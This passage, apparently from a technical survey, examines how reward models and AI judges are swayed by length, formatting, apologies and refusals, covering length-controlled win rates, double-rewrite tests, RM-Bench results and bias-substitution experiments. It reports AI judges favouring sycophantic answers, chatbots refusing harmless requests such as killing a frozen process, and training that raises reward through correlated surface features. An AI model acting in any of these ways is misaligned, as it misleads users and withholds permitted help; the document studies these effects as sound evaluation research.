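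Weng and colleagues also trained a version with an extra reward for brevity, given only for responses that scored above average for their prompt. Without length control, this version scored slightly below the ordinary trained model on hard prompts (20.40 against 21.03), but with length control it scored slightly above (17.30 against 16.60). The intervals overlap, so this reversal is not evidence that the brevity reward improved quality.

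The published lengths don't explain why the lead shrank so much more on hard prompts. Total output grew by only 5% there, compared with 32% on creative writing. But those totals include the model's hidden reasoning, so the answers themselves could have grown by a different amount. Some of the lost lead may also reflect real quality, since length can be a mediator.

### Predicting outside the data

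A regression always gives a prediction for responses of equal length, even if the data contains almost none. Dubois and colleagues showed how this can mislead by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for the few that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but an unrestricted version of the length-controlled formula gave 25.9%. The bad answers were very short and the good ones were about as long as the baseline's, so the regression attributed the failures to length.

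Dubois and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute more of the failures to the chatbot. The win rate fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. Averaging separate win rates for longer and shorter answers was even more vulnerable, and raised the raw win rate by 40.8 points.

Refusal pairs can cause the same problem without any tampering. If nearly every refusal is shorter than the competing answer, many combinations of γ and δ fit the labels about equally well, and small changes to the data can shift the effect from length to refusal. Penalizing large coefficients stabilizes the estimates, but it also partly determines how the regression divides the effect between the two. The doubly robust methods from the previous section can't make up for the lack of pairs with similar lengths either. Before interpreting the coefficients,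 the analyst should count the pairs in which the refusal is as long as the answer, and limit the conclusions to the range of length gaps in the data.

### Choosing the wrong formula

Common measures of the length gap can rank the same pairs differently. In this table, the standard deviation of the length difference is 200 words.

| Word counts | Difference | tanh(difference / 200) | Difference / sum |
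|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 50 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 550 and 500 | 50 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 600 and 200 | 400 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

AlpacaEval's formula gives the first two pairs the same length gap, while Arena's gives the first pair a gap nearly seven times that of the second. The data from Hu and colleagues favour ratios, but a single coefficient on either measure cannot represent the fall in win rate beyond about 700 words.

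An error in the regression formula tends to make the reward model look better than it is. Suppose the labeller prefers longer responses up to 700 words and shorter ones beyond that, and the reward model scores length the same way. A straight line captures only part of this shared preference. The reward model's margin captures the rest, so its coefficient makes the two appear to agree on qualities other than length. Using several length bins or a flexible curve instead of the line reduces this error. If the margin's contribution changes a lot between reasonable formulas, the analyst should report the range.

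A single length coefficient also fails when the effect of length differs between prompts. For the two judges who share only a preference for shorter summaries and longer stories, a regression would estimate a single length coefficient as zero and attribute all their agreement to the margin. Separate length coefficients for summaries and stories would reduce the margin's contribution to zero. AlpacaEval's formula has one length coefficient per chatbot across all 805 instructions, so it can't detect this pattern.

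### Ceilings that create false interactions

Letting effects differ by prompt type can produce a false interaction when the labels come from ratings with a fixed maximum. Suppose an AI judge rates responses from 1 to 10 and values an added explanation at 2 points on every prompt. On benign prompts, the explanation raises a typical rating from 6 to 8. On harmful prompts, a typical refusal already scores 9, so the explanation can raise its rating only to 10. An analyst who compares the 2-point and 1-point increases, a method known as difference-in-differences, would find an interaction between explanation and prompt type that is due entirely to the cap on ratings.

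Percentages also compress differences near 0% and 100%. A rise of 1 in log-odds takes a win rate from 50% to 73%, but from 90% only to 96%. An analyst who subtracts percentages would therefore find an effect about four times as large on prompts that start at 50% as on prompts that start at 90%, even though the effect is the same in log-odds. Logistic regression is usually a better choice for win rates and agreement rates, but it can't recover differences that the judge's rating scale has already cut off.

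Turning such ratings into preference pairs makes the ceiling harder to see but doesn't remove it. Two responses that both reach 10 become a tie, even if the judge would have preferred one in a direct comparison. Dropping ties then removes many of the pairs in which both responses are good. The analyst can check for this by counting the ratings at the top and bottom of the scale for each type of prompt. If there are many, asking the judge to choose between the two responses directly is better.

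## Testing with rewritten and purpose-built pairs

Matching and regression depend on the pairs a dataset contains. A more direct test is to change one feature of a response and see how the reward score or the label changes. Both versions answer the same prompt and share most of their content, so differences between prompts, chatbots or annotators can't explain the result. Changing only one feature is difficult because researchers usually use a language model to rewrite the response, and it tends to fix typos and formatting too.

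### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with these unwanted changes by rewriting each response twice. To measure the effect of length, they:

1. Take a response and note whether it is long or short.
2. Ask GPT-4o to make a short response longer, or a long one shorter, and change nothing else.
3. Ask GPT-4o to reverse the change, starting from the new version.
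4. Score both rewrites with the reward model and ignore the original.

The estimate is the average difference over all responses:

effect of length = average of [ r(x, longer rewrite) − r(x, shorter rewrite) ].

One of their examples shows why the original has to be left out of the comparison. They tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it presumably doesn't. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review, starting with "It", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great", corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the clean version to start with "It" again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them correctly shows no effect.

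The unwanted changes cancel out if they are equally likely in both directions and add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the feature under study. Correcting typos probably meets the first condition, since GPT-4o does it whatever else it is changing.

Reber and colleagues also tested the method on length, using a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. The classifier's output should depend on whether a review is positive and hardly at all on its length. They varied the data until all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. A simple comparison of long and short reviews then showed a large effect of length, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

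### How much of the length effect remains

On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger length effects than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison.

Eight randomly chosen examples in their appendix show how the two methods give different results. The responses come from ELI5, a dataset of answers to questions on an online forum, and the scores come from the reward model ArmoRM. On average, the longer version scores 0.019 higher when each original is compared with its first rewrite, but only 0.002 higher when the two rewrites are compared. In one example, a hastily typed list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134. The longer rewrite, which also had proper capitals and formatting, scored 0.174. Shortening that rewrite lowered the score to 0.163, so most of the gain remained.

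But the shortened version also kept some of the explanation that GPT-4o had added, such as why small drives suit compact devices. The two rewrites may therefore differ less in length than the original and the first rewrite, which would make the length effect look smaller. Reporting the effect per doubling of length would help correct for this.

The claim about length bias is also too broad. The simple comparison pools responses to different prompts, but Singhal and colleagues also found large correlations with length among responses to the same prompt. In Fein and colleagues' test, lengthening correct solutions changed some models' choices. RATE better supports a narrower claim about the size of the effect in the models it covers.

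### Five features judged by models and people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare reward models with people. It studied length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote its answers to add the feature, and then rewrote those versions to remove it. The two rewrites of each answer formed a pair.

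Four reward models, all trained on a preference dataset from the company Skywork, scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote became the human label.

The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. They preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. However, three AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

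People liked the longer answers in Hu and colleagues' study, but those answers were written to give more detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead asked only for more length.

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Their overall rates of choosing the altered version differed from people's by an average of 20.5 percentage points. That difference accounts for about half of the disagreement. The rest consists of disagreements in opposite directions, which cancel out in the overall rates.

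Some of this disagreement is probably noise in the human labels. On the length pairs, an average of 71.9% of the votes matched the majority. Three people choosing between two responses at random would average 75%, so the votes show little agreement about individual pairs. The overall preference for shorter versions is more reliable, since the majority chose them in about 59 of the 89 pairs that had a clear winner.

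The researchers then trained the reward models on new pairs in which the losing response was altered, for example by making it longer or vaguer. Training on the length pairs made the models choose the longer version 15.2 points less often, but it reduced their disagreement with people by only 3.4 points, with an interval from a 17.8-point decrease to an 11.0-point increase. A reward model can therefore choose the longer response about as often as people do, but in different pairs.

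The comparison is weaker for vagueness and structure. The researchers supplied the human labels for vagueness themselves because the questions needed expertise. The instruction they published for removing structure is the same as the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error, but it makes the structure pairs hard to check.

### Deleting a feature

Deletion can be cleaner than rewriting because removing bold text or emojis doesn't change the words. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) paired responses that contained a formatting feature with copies that had it removed, using 200 pairs for each feature. The table shows how often different judges preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half.

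| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |

The last three are reward models. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce several biases. Its preference for bold text is weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists is stronger.

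These habits can produce large differences in agreement with AI labels. If the judges' choices were unrelated apart from the effect of emojis, the formula for two judges with one shared habit would give ArmoRM about 54% agreement with GPT-4 Turbo on the emoji pairs and FsfairX about 24%, a 30-point gap due entirely to emojis.

A small share of biased training data can make a reward model favor a particular format. When Zhang and colleagues added pairs that favored bold text, amounting to 0.7% of the training set, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%.

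### Crossing correctness with style

Changing one feature of a response shows whether that feature affects a reward model's score, but not whether the effect is large enough to make a worse answer score higher. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,327 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. In one example, the incorrect response names quantum entanglement instead of superposition as the concept that Schrödinger's cat illustrates. A reward model gave the correct response 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47, but gave a longer response with the same error 4.66.

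GPT-4o produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
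| **Correct, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The easy score covers comparisons in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, and the hard score covers those in which the incorrect one does. The normal score measures how often the reward model scores the correct response higher when the styles match. A rule that always chose the more elaborate response would score 100% on easy and 0% on hard.

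The table gives some published scores. The 2024 figures come from Liu and colleagues, and the newer ones from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) and *Open Rubric System* (2026).

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 2024 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 | 2024 |
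| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 | 2024 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 | 2025 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 15.6 | 2026 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 2026 |

In 2024, the model with the highest average score did worse than guessing when style favored the wrong answer. The best newer models are right most of the time even in those cases. Small differences between models mean little, though, because published scores for the same model vary. Liu and colleagues report a hard score of 50.2 for OffsetBias, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 56.9.

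The gap between easy and hard comparisons can shrink even if style influences the model as much as before, because the same bonus for elaborate style changes fewer choices when the model recognises errors more reliably. We can roughly separate the two effects if we assume that margins follow a normal distribution and that style raises the mean margin on easy comparisons and lowers it by the same amount on hard ones. Between the first and last models in the table, the gap falls by 75%, but the shift due to style falls only from 0.66 to 0.39 standard deviations, or about 40%, so better recognition of correct content accounts for much of the improvement.

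Retraining can also change the style preference alone. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's easy and hard scores, then retrained the model with different weights on the pairs. The hard score rose from 42.4 to 56.6 and the easy score fell from 87.6 to 73.6, while the normal score changed little, from 70.6 to 69.1. The retrained model would look worse than the original on a test set where the correct response usually has the more elaborate style.

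RM-Bench's style categories also differ in content. Correct chat responses average 40 tokens in the concise style and 351 in the detailed one. A labeller could reasonably prefer a long, informative answer with one small error to a correct one-sentence summary. The length gap is smaller in mathematics, where the averages are 319 and 500 tokens.

### When the request calls for a style

In RM-Bench, style should never decide which response wins. But users sometimes want a particular style, and a reward model should then take it into account. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) generated four responses to each of 1,097 prompts, varying features such as formality and conciseness, and then wrote new prompts that each made a different response the best choice. For a question about armed robbery, they wrote one prompt for a user who wants a precise legal definition and another for a user who wants an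 explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop.

This design removes the advantage of any fixed style preference, because a reward model that ranked the four responses the same way for every prompt would be right on exactly half of the pairs. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was right on 70.0%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was right on 68.0% but averages 92.8% on RM-Bench, so ignoring an irrelevant style is evidently easier than recognising when a style is relevant.

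### Separating a refusal from its wording

The same approach can separate the decision to refuse from the wording of the refusal. Suppose a user asks, "How do I kill a frozen Python process?" The request is harmless, since killing a process means stopping a program, but an overcautious chatbot might refuse it. An analyst writes four responses:

| | Answers | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | "Run ps to find its number, then run kill with that number." | "I won't give instructions for killing anything, whatever the reason may be." |
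| **Apologetic** | "I'm sorry you're stuck, and I know how frustrating this is. Run ps to find its number, then run kill with that number." | "I'm sorry you're stuck, and I know how frustrating this is. I won't give instructions for killing anything, whatever the reason may be." |

Both plain responses have 12 words and both apologetic ones have 23. Responses in the same column share a decision but differ in wording, while those in the same row share a tone and length but differ in decision.

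In an invented example, a reward model scores a plain answer 3.0, an apologetic answer 3.2, a plain refusal 0.5 and an apologetic refusal 2.0. The apology adds 0.2 to an answer but 1.5 to a refusal. Refusing lowers the score by 2.5 with plain wording and by 1.2 with apologetic wording. An ordinary dataset might contain mostly plain answers and apologetic refusals. Comparing those gives a difference of only 1.0, which understates how much this model penalises refusing.

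People and an AI judge would label the same pairs. If their choices were similar within rows but different within columns, that would suggest they agree about refusing but disagree about wording. The analyst would repeat the test with many requests, including harmful ones that should be refused, and with several phrasings of each response so that no single phrase determines the result.

The apology also lengthens the response, so a third version should replace it with 11 neutral words. Explanations are harder to fit into the design because a refusal can give a reason for refusing, but an answer has no equivalent. The analyst can therefore compare explained refusals only with unexplained ones.

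Existing studies cover parts of this design, but none of the four below varies the decision and the wording independently at equal length and collects both human and AI labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added apologies to responses without changing the decision. RM-Bench pairs refusals with answers in all three styles for its safety prompts, but length and formatting change along with the decision in most comparisons, and the benchmark has no separate human and AI labels. Zhou and Li varied the wording of answers to harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but removed refusals. Zheng and colleagues' ratings of refusal strategies reflect changes in wording, length and content together.

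Controlling only for style can make a reward model worse at judging refusals. When Wang and colleagues reduced their model's preference for elaborate responses, its accuracy collapsed on RM-Bench's harmless safety prompts, where the correct response answers and the incorrect one refuses. They traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs.

### Limits of rewriting

Rewriting leaves traces of the model that did it. Double rewriting puts those traces on both sides of the comparison, but the result still describes how a reward model scores text in GPT-4o's style. An AI judge may also favor text it wrote itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write and to judge the responses, so this bias is a particular concern there.

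Length is especially hard to change by itself, because lengthening a response usually adds content and shortening it removes some. These content changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they don't cancel out. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to hold content fixed by adding or deleting only filler and repetition, then checking with a classifier that the meaning is the same. When a reward model prefers the longer response in a pair, they use these edits to match one response's length to the other's and see whether the preference reverses. They classify the pair as length-biased if more than half of these comparisons reverse.

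A reversal could also come from the rewording itself, particularly when the margin is small. Paraphrasing the response at its original length would show how often that happens. Obvious filler is easier to spot than the padding chatbots write, so it is worth testing two longer versions, one with filler and one with relevant detail, and reporting their results separately.

Some rewrites are strange, and a reward model's score for a strange sentence is weak evidence of how it scores ordinary responses. When asked to make neutral text negative, GPT-4o turned a question about folding clothes to the same size into one about making them "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues dealt with this by reading samples and avoiding datasets where the feature being changed made no sense.

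Even good rewrites can make a feature look more important than it is, as with Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's near-identical pairs. ArmoRM preferred bold text in 98% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, but that rate doesn't measure how much bold text adds to the score. An analyst should compare the average change in score with the score margins in ordinary pairs. If bold text adds 0.1 and most margins are around 2, it will rarely change which response scores higher.

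## When a remaining gap is evidence of different values

A reward model may agree with an AI judge more often than with people, and this gap may shrink when an analyst compares only responses of equal length. Researchers disagree about whether the smaller gap is more accurate. It is if length is a nuisance, but if people want the detail that longer responses contain, controlling for length removes part of the disagreement the analyst set out to measure. The problem is worse for refusals, because whether to refuse is often a question of values.

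### The case for removing length

Reward models may learn to favour length even when their training data was never meant to reward it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports an experiment with Skywork's preference data, which it describes as having no explicit preference for length. The reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.53 on RM-Bench. The paper's correction lowered that only to 0.47, the lowest of any method tested.

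It's less clear that the data was neutral. Wang and colleagues, who trained on the same dataset, think surface features such as length do predict the winner in it. The correlation also probably pools responses to different prompts, which can make a length effect look larger or smaller than it is.

Correcting for length usually lowers agreement on pairs where the longer response won. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* argues that this drop doesn't mean the model has become worse at judging responses. A rule that always picks the longer response would get all of those pairs right. Those pairs made up 58% of the paper's test set, so a model that stops using length can also lose overall agreement.

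Fein and colleagues take a middle position, objecting to a length effect only when it can make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. This criterion works for school mathematics, where anyone can check the answer. It doesn't work for a question like how to comfort a grieving friend, because there is no agreed correct answer to help separate useful detail from padding.

### The case for keeping it

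Bu, Huo and colleagues argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) that the right length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants a fuller answer than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. If so, a length correction that treats every question alike will remove a real preference along with the bias.

They trained reward models on WebGPT, the dataset of human comparisons between long answers. One model used training data balanced by length. Another used Odin, a method that splits the reward into a length score and a quality score and then discards the length score. Their own adaptive method keeps both scores and predicts from the prompt how much the length score should count:

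reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score.

The last column below gives each model's agreement if longer and shorter answers had each won half the pairs.

| Reward model | Agreement | Correlation with length | Errors where the longer answer won | Errors where the shorter answer won | Agreement, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 58.2% |
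| Length-balanced | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.2% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 61.5% |

Both standard corrections removed most of the correlation with length, but they lowered agreement by three to four points and more than doubled the errors on pairs where annotators preferred the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call this overcorrection.

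*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* calls a pair "length-sensitive" whenever the longer answer won. The annotator may have chosen that answer because it was correct, regardless of its length. Any model that stops favouring length will make more errors on these pairs and fewer on the others. When the two groups are weighted equally, the balanced model does slightly better than the ordinary one, which supports the paper's argument. But equal weights aren't neutral either, because they favour models that ignore length.

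The adaptive model is better evidence for Bu and colleagues' view because it beats the ordinary model under both weightings. Its scores barely correlate with length overall, yet its error rates imply that it picks the longer answer about 60% of the time. An analyst who checked only the correlation would conclude that it ignores length.

Bu and colleagues also trained a chatbot with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the two chatbots' answers. Answers averaged 125 tokens from the chatbot trained with the length-balanced reward model and 261 from the one trained with the ordinary model. On questions where annotators had originally preferred the longer answer, the length-balanced chatbot won 20% of comparisons and lost 56%. On the other questions, it won 30% and lost 34%. The annotators' labels therefore helped predict where GPT-4o would prefer a longer answer, as we'd expect if some questions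 call for more detail.

This result is only suggestive. The published percentages are all multiples of two, which would fit a test of 50 questions of each kind. If that was the sample size, the difference between the two kinds of question is about twice its standard error. GPT-4o may also have its own preference for length.

Length correction also lowers agreement by different amounts on different datasets. For the same WebGPT-trained models, the two standard corrections lowered agreement by less than half a point on pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, but by more than six points on Stack's technical questions.

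### Two gaps that answer different questions

Part of the dispute arises because people use one number to answer two questions. The total gap is the reward model's rate of agreement with the AI labels, over all pairs, minus its rate with the human labels. It shows whose choices the reward model reproduces more often on this kind of data, for whatever reason. A developer deciding which labels the model can stand in for needs this number, and controlling for length would give them the wrong answer.

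The controlled gap is the standardised version of the same difference, using only strata in which the responses are about equally long and either both refuse or neither does. It shows whether the reward model still agrees more with one labeller when neither length nor refusal can determine the choice. In the invented audit of 1,000 pairs, the total gap was 14.7 points and the gap on pairs of non-refusing responses of near-equal length was 1 point. Both figures can be right because they cover different sets of pairs.

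Controlling for length removes differences in detail that arise because one response is longer, but it keeps differences in detail between responses of the same length. Suppose two responses have 200 words each, and one contains six useful facts while the other contains three and some repetition. A labeller who values detail will still prefer the first.

The controlled gap leaves out refusal pairs, which are the only pairs that show whether a labeller thinks the chatbot should refuse. The controlled gap can therefore be zero even if there is complete disagreement about refusing.

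### Correcting the reward model can move the bias

Besides adjusting the comparison, developers also adjust the reward model itself, which can have side effects that an agreement rate doesn't reveal. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that when training can no longer raise the reward through one surface feature, it may do so through a correlated one.

They write the reward as a weighted sum of measurable features, such as length and expressed confidence, plus a remainder:

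R = g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + remainder.

Each φ is a feature and each g is the reward's reliance on it, estimated by regression on a fixed set of test responses. Subtracting g₁φ₁ removes the reliance on length in that set and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so the correction always appears to work there. But reinforcement learning then changes which responses the chatbot writes. In the standard theory, the trained chatbot's probability of writing a response y is

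π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / β ),

where π₀ is the original chatbot and β limits how far training can move away from it. Responses that were rare in the test set can become common, and the reward may depend on length and confidence differently there.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that test-set scores can't always reveal the problem. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, but different starting chatbots. In one case the correction succeeds cleanly. In another it improves the chatbot's true quality but strengthens a different bias. In the other two, quality falls, and in one of these the chatbot also shifts to another bias. Any score computed from the test data, including an agreement rate, is identical in all four cases, even if the analyst knows the true quality of every response. The proof doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

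They also produced it in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran each of three settings four times.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
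| Accuracy on open-ended trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the length penalty, training didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models score the lack of hedging as confidence. Alternatively, the model may have had fewer words in which to work out an answer, which could lower accuracy without any new bias.

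They also retested the correction by Huang and colleagues that subtracts the average score at each length. Across five reward models on AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between score and length, pooled across prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But pooling hid an overcorrection. Among responses to the same prompt, the four newer models now tended to score longer responses lower, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

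A correction can lower quality because it subtracts too much or because the feature carries real information about quality. A smaller correction would help in the first case but generally won't solve the problem in the second, which is the case that worries Bu and colleagues.

If a developer retrains the reward model to ignore length and its gap with human labels changes, the change may reflect a new reliance on confidence or some other feature, so it isn't a clean measure of how much length contributed. Stratifying pairs by length or adding length to a regression avoids this problem because the reward model stays the same.

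### How much of a broader correction is length?

Wang and colleagues' method for reducing a reward model's preference for elaborate responses assigns weights to the training pairs. These weights have a correlation of −0.23 with how much longer the chosen response is than the rejected one, so a linear relationship with length explains only about 5% of their variation. For comparison, they also retrained the model with weights based on length alone.

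| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Full correction | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length-only weights raised the hard score by 30 points, compared with 12 for the full correction. But they lowered the easy score by 41 points and reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the full correction. The resulting model has the opposite bias, since it does better when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

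This comparison doesn't show that every length-only correction would fail. It comes from a single run, and the researchers deliberately made the weights depend very steeply on length, without tuning them. Weights that depend less steeply on length might do much better.

The refusal pairs are more informative about values. The full correction reduced the average weight to 0.27 for the 2,112 training pairs in which the chosen response answered the request, the rejected one refused, and the answer had more than twice as many words. The average for the whole dataset was 0.97. Pairs with the same kind of length imbalance, but in which the rejected response was not a refusal, averaged 0.56. By this comparison, length accounts for about 60% of the reduction, and the rest seems specific to refusals.

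Length could still explain some of that remainder. The comparison pairs only had to exceed the same two-to-one length ratio, and an answer can be many times longer than a one-line refusal. When the answer was no longer than the refusal it beat, the average weight was 1.07, slightly above the overall average. If the correction had been acting on refusals regardless of length, it should have lowered those pairs' weights too.

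More than 90% of the 2,112 pairs came from harmless requests that merely looked suspicious, so they taught the model to prefer answering over refusing unnecessarily. When Wang and colleagues restored those pairs to a weight of 1, the drop in accuracy on easy comparisons for harmless safety prompts shrank from 44 points to 13. The improvement on hard comparisons remained, so the change restored much of the model's judgement about when to refuse without bringing back the style bias.

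### What each explanation predicts

An artifact is a gap caused by surface features, labelling noise or errors in detecting refusals. It can be the same total size as a gap caused by different values, but the two usually give different results in further tests.

| Test | If the gap is an artifact | If values differ |
|---|---|---|
| Compare responses of equal length | The gap mostly disappears | The gap remains, though it may shrink if one labeller values detail more |
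| Rewrite the responses | Filler, formatting or an apology changes the choice | The choice changes with the content or the decision to refuse, and filler has little effect |
| Vary the style of refusal | The gap depends on wording, and may reverse | The gap is similar for bare, explained and apologetic refusals |
| Compare contested with neutral prompts | The gap is similar on both, once length and refusals are matched | The gap is larger on contested prompts |
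| Use another refusal detector | The gap changes noticeably | The gap stays about the same |
| Compare with the noise ceiling of the same stratum | The gap disappears after allowing for noise in each set of labels | The gap remains |

No single row is decisive. A person who objects to being lectured may reject an explained refusal and accept a bare one, and that objection is arguably a value. Comparing contested and neutral prompts requires careful matching, because *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that length affects people's ratings more in conversations about controversial topics. A pure length effect could therefore also be larger on contested prompts.

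The last row requires a calculation. Suppose that within one stratum a reward model agrees with 64% of the human labels and 72% of the AI labels. Two people agree with each other on 68% of those pairs, and two runs of the AI judge agree on 90%. The square-root formula from the first section gives ceilings of 80% for the human labels and about 95% for the AI labels. If labelling errors are random, the rate at which the reward model picks the response each labeller really considers better is

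q = 1/2 + (A − 1/2) / (2C − 1),

where A is the agreement rate and C is the ceiling. This gives 73% for people and 75% for the AI judge, so most of the eight-point gap came from noisier human labels.

The same calculation can also hide a difference in values, because the ceiling formula counts every disagreement between people as error. Having each person label the same pairs twice helps separate errors from differences in values, because random slips change between sessions while settled preferences mostly stay the same. Two runs of one AI judge likewise measure only its consistency, so they should be compared with repeated labels from the same person where possible.

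The ceiling also has to come from the stratum under study. People may agree easily about which of two recipes is clearer but disagree often about refusals, in which case a ceiling for the whole dataset would be too high for the refusal pairs.

If a gap passes most of these tests and its interval excludes zero, it is good evidence of different values. An unmeasured feature could still explain the gap, and a Γ analysis of matched pairs can show how strong that feature would have to be.

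### Reward models that disagree about one-word answers

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence of a difference that length and refusals can't explain. The study covers ten leading reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. A reward model's base model is the language model it is built from.

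Each reward model scored one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The researchers took the words from a dictionary that psychologists had developed to measure agency, or concern with individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion, or concern with relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

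On prompts for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On prompts for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random rank from the group that ranked a category higher would be higher than a random rank from the other group about 61% of the time, so the two groups overlap a lot.

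The highest-scoring answers differ more visibly. On average, five of the Gemma models' top ten answers were communion words and none were agency words. The Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The ten models came from different developers and used different data, so something other than the base model might have caused the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and training settings for both, and the same difference appeared. With Skywork's 77,000 pairs, it narrowed during the first part of training and then stabilised without closing. Roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset largely removed it, though a model built on Qwen still differed from both after that much training. The original language models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they assigned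 to the words, which suggests that the difference began before preference training.

The design rules out several alternative explanations. Every answer is one word, so a preference for detail can have almost no effect. Some words take more tokens than others, but a preference for more tokens, or for familiar words, would favour the same words whether the prompt asked for the best or the worst thing. No answer is a refusal, so a bias against refusals or apologies cannot contribute. In the controlled experiment, both models also learned from the same labels, which rules out differences between annotators.

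The reversal matters because not every result showed it. Another analysis used a dictionary of moral words. The Gemma models ranked words about care higher for the best thing and lower for the worst, as expected if the two groups of models had different values. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the groups ran in the same direction on both kinds of prompt. That pattern could equally come from a tendency to score certain words higher in any context.

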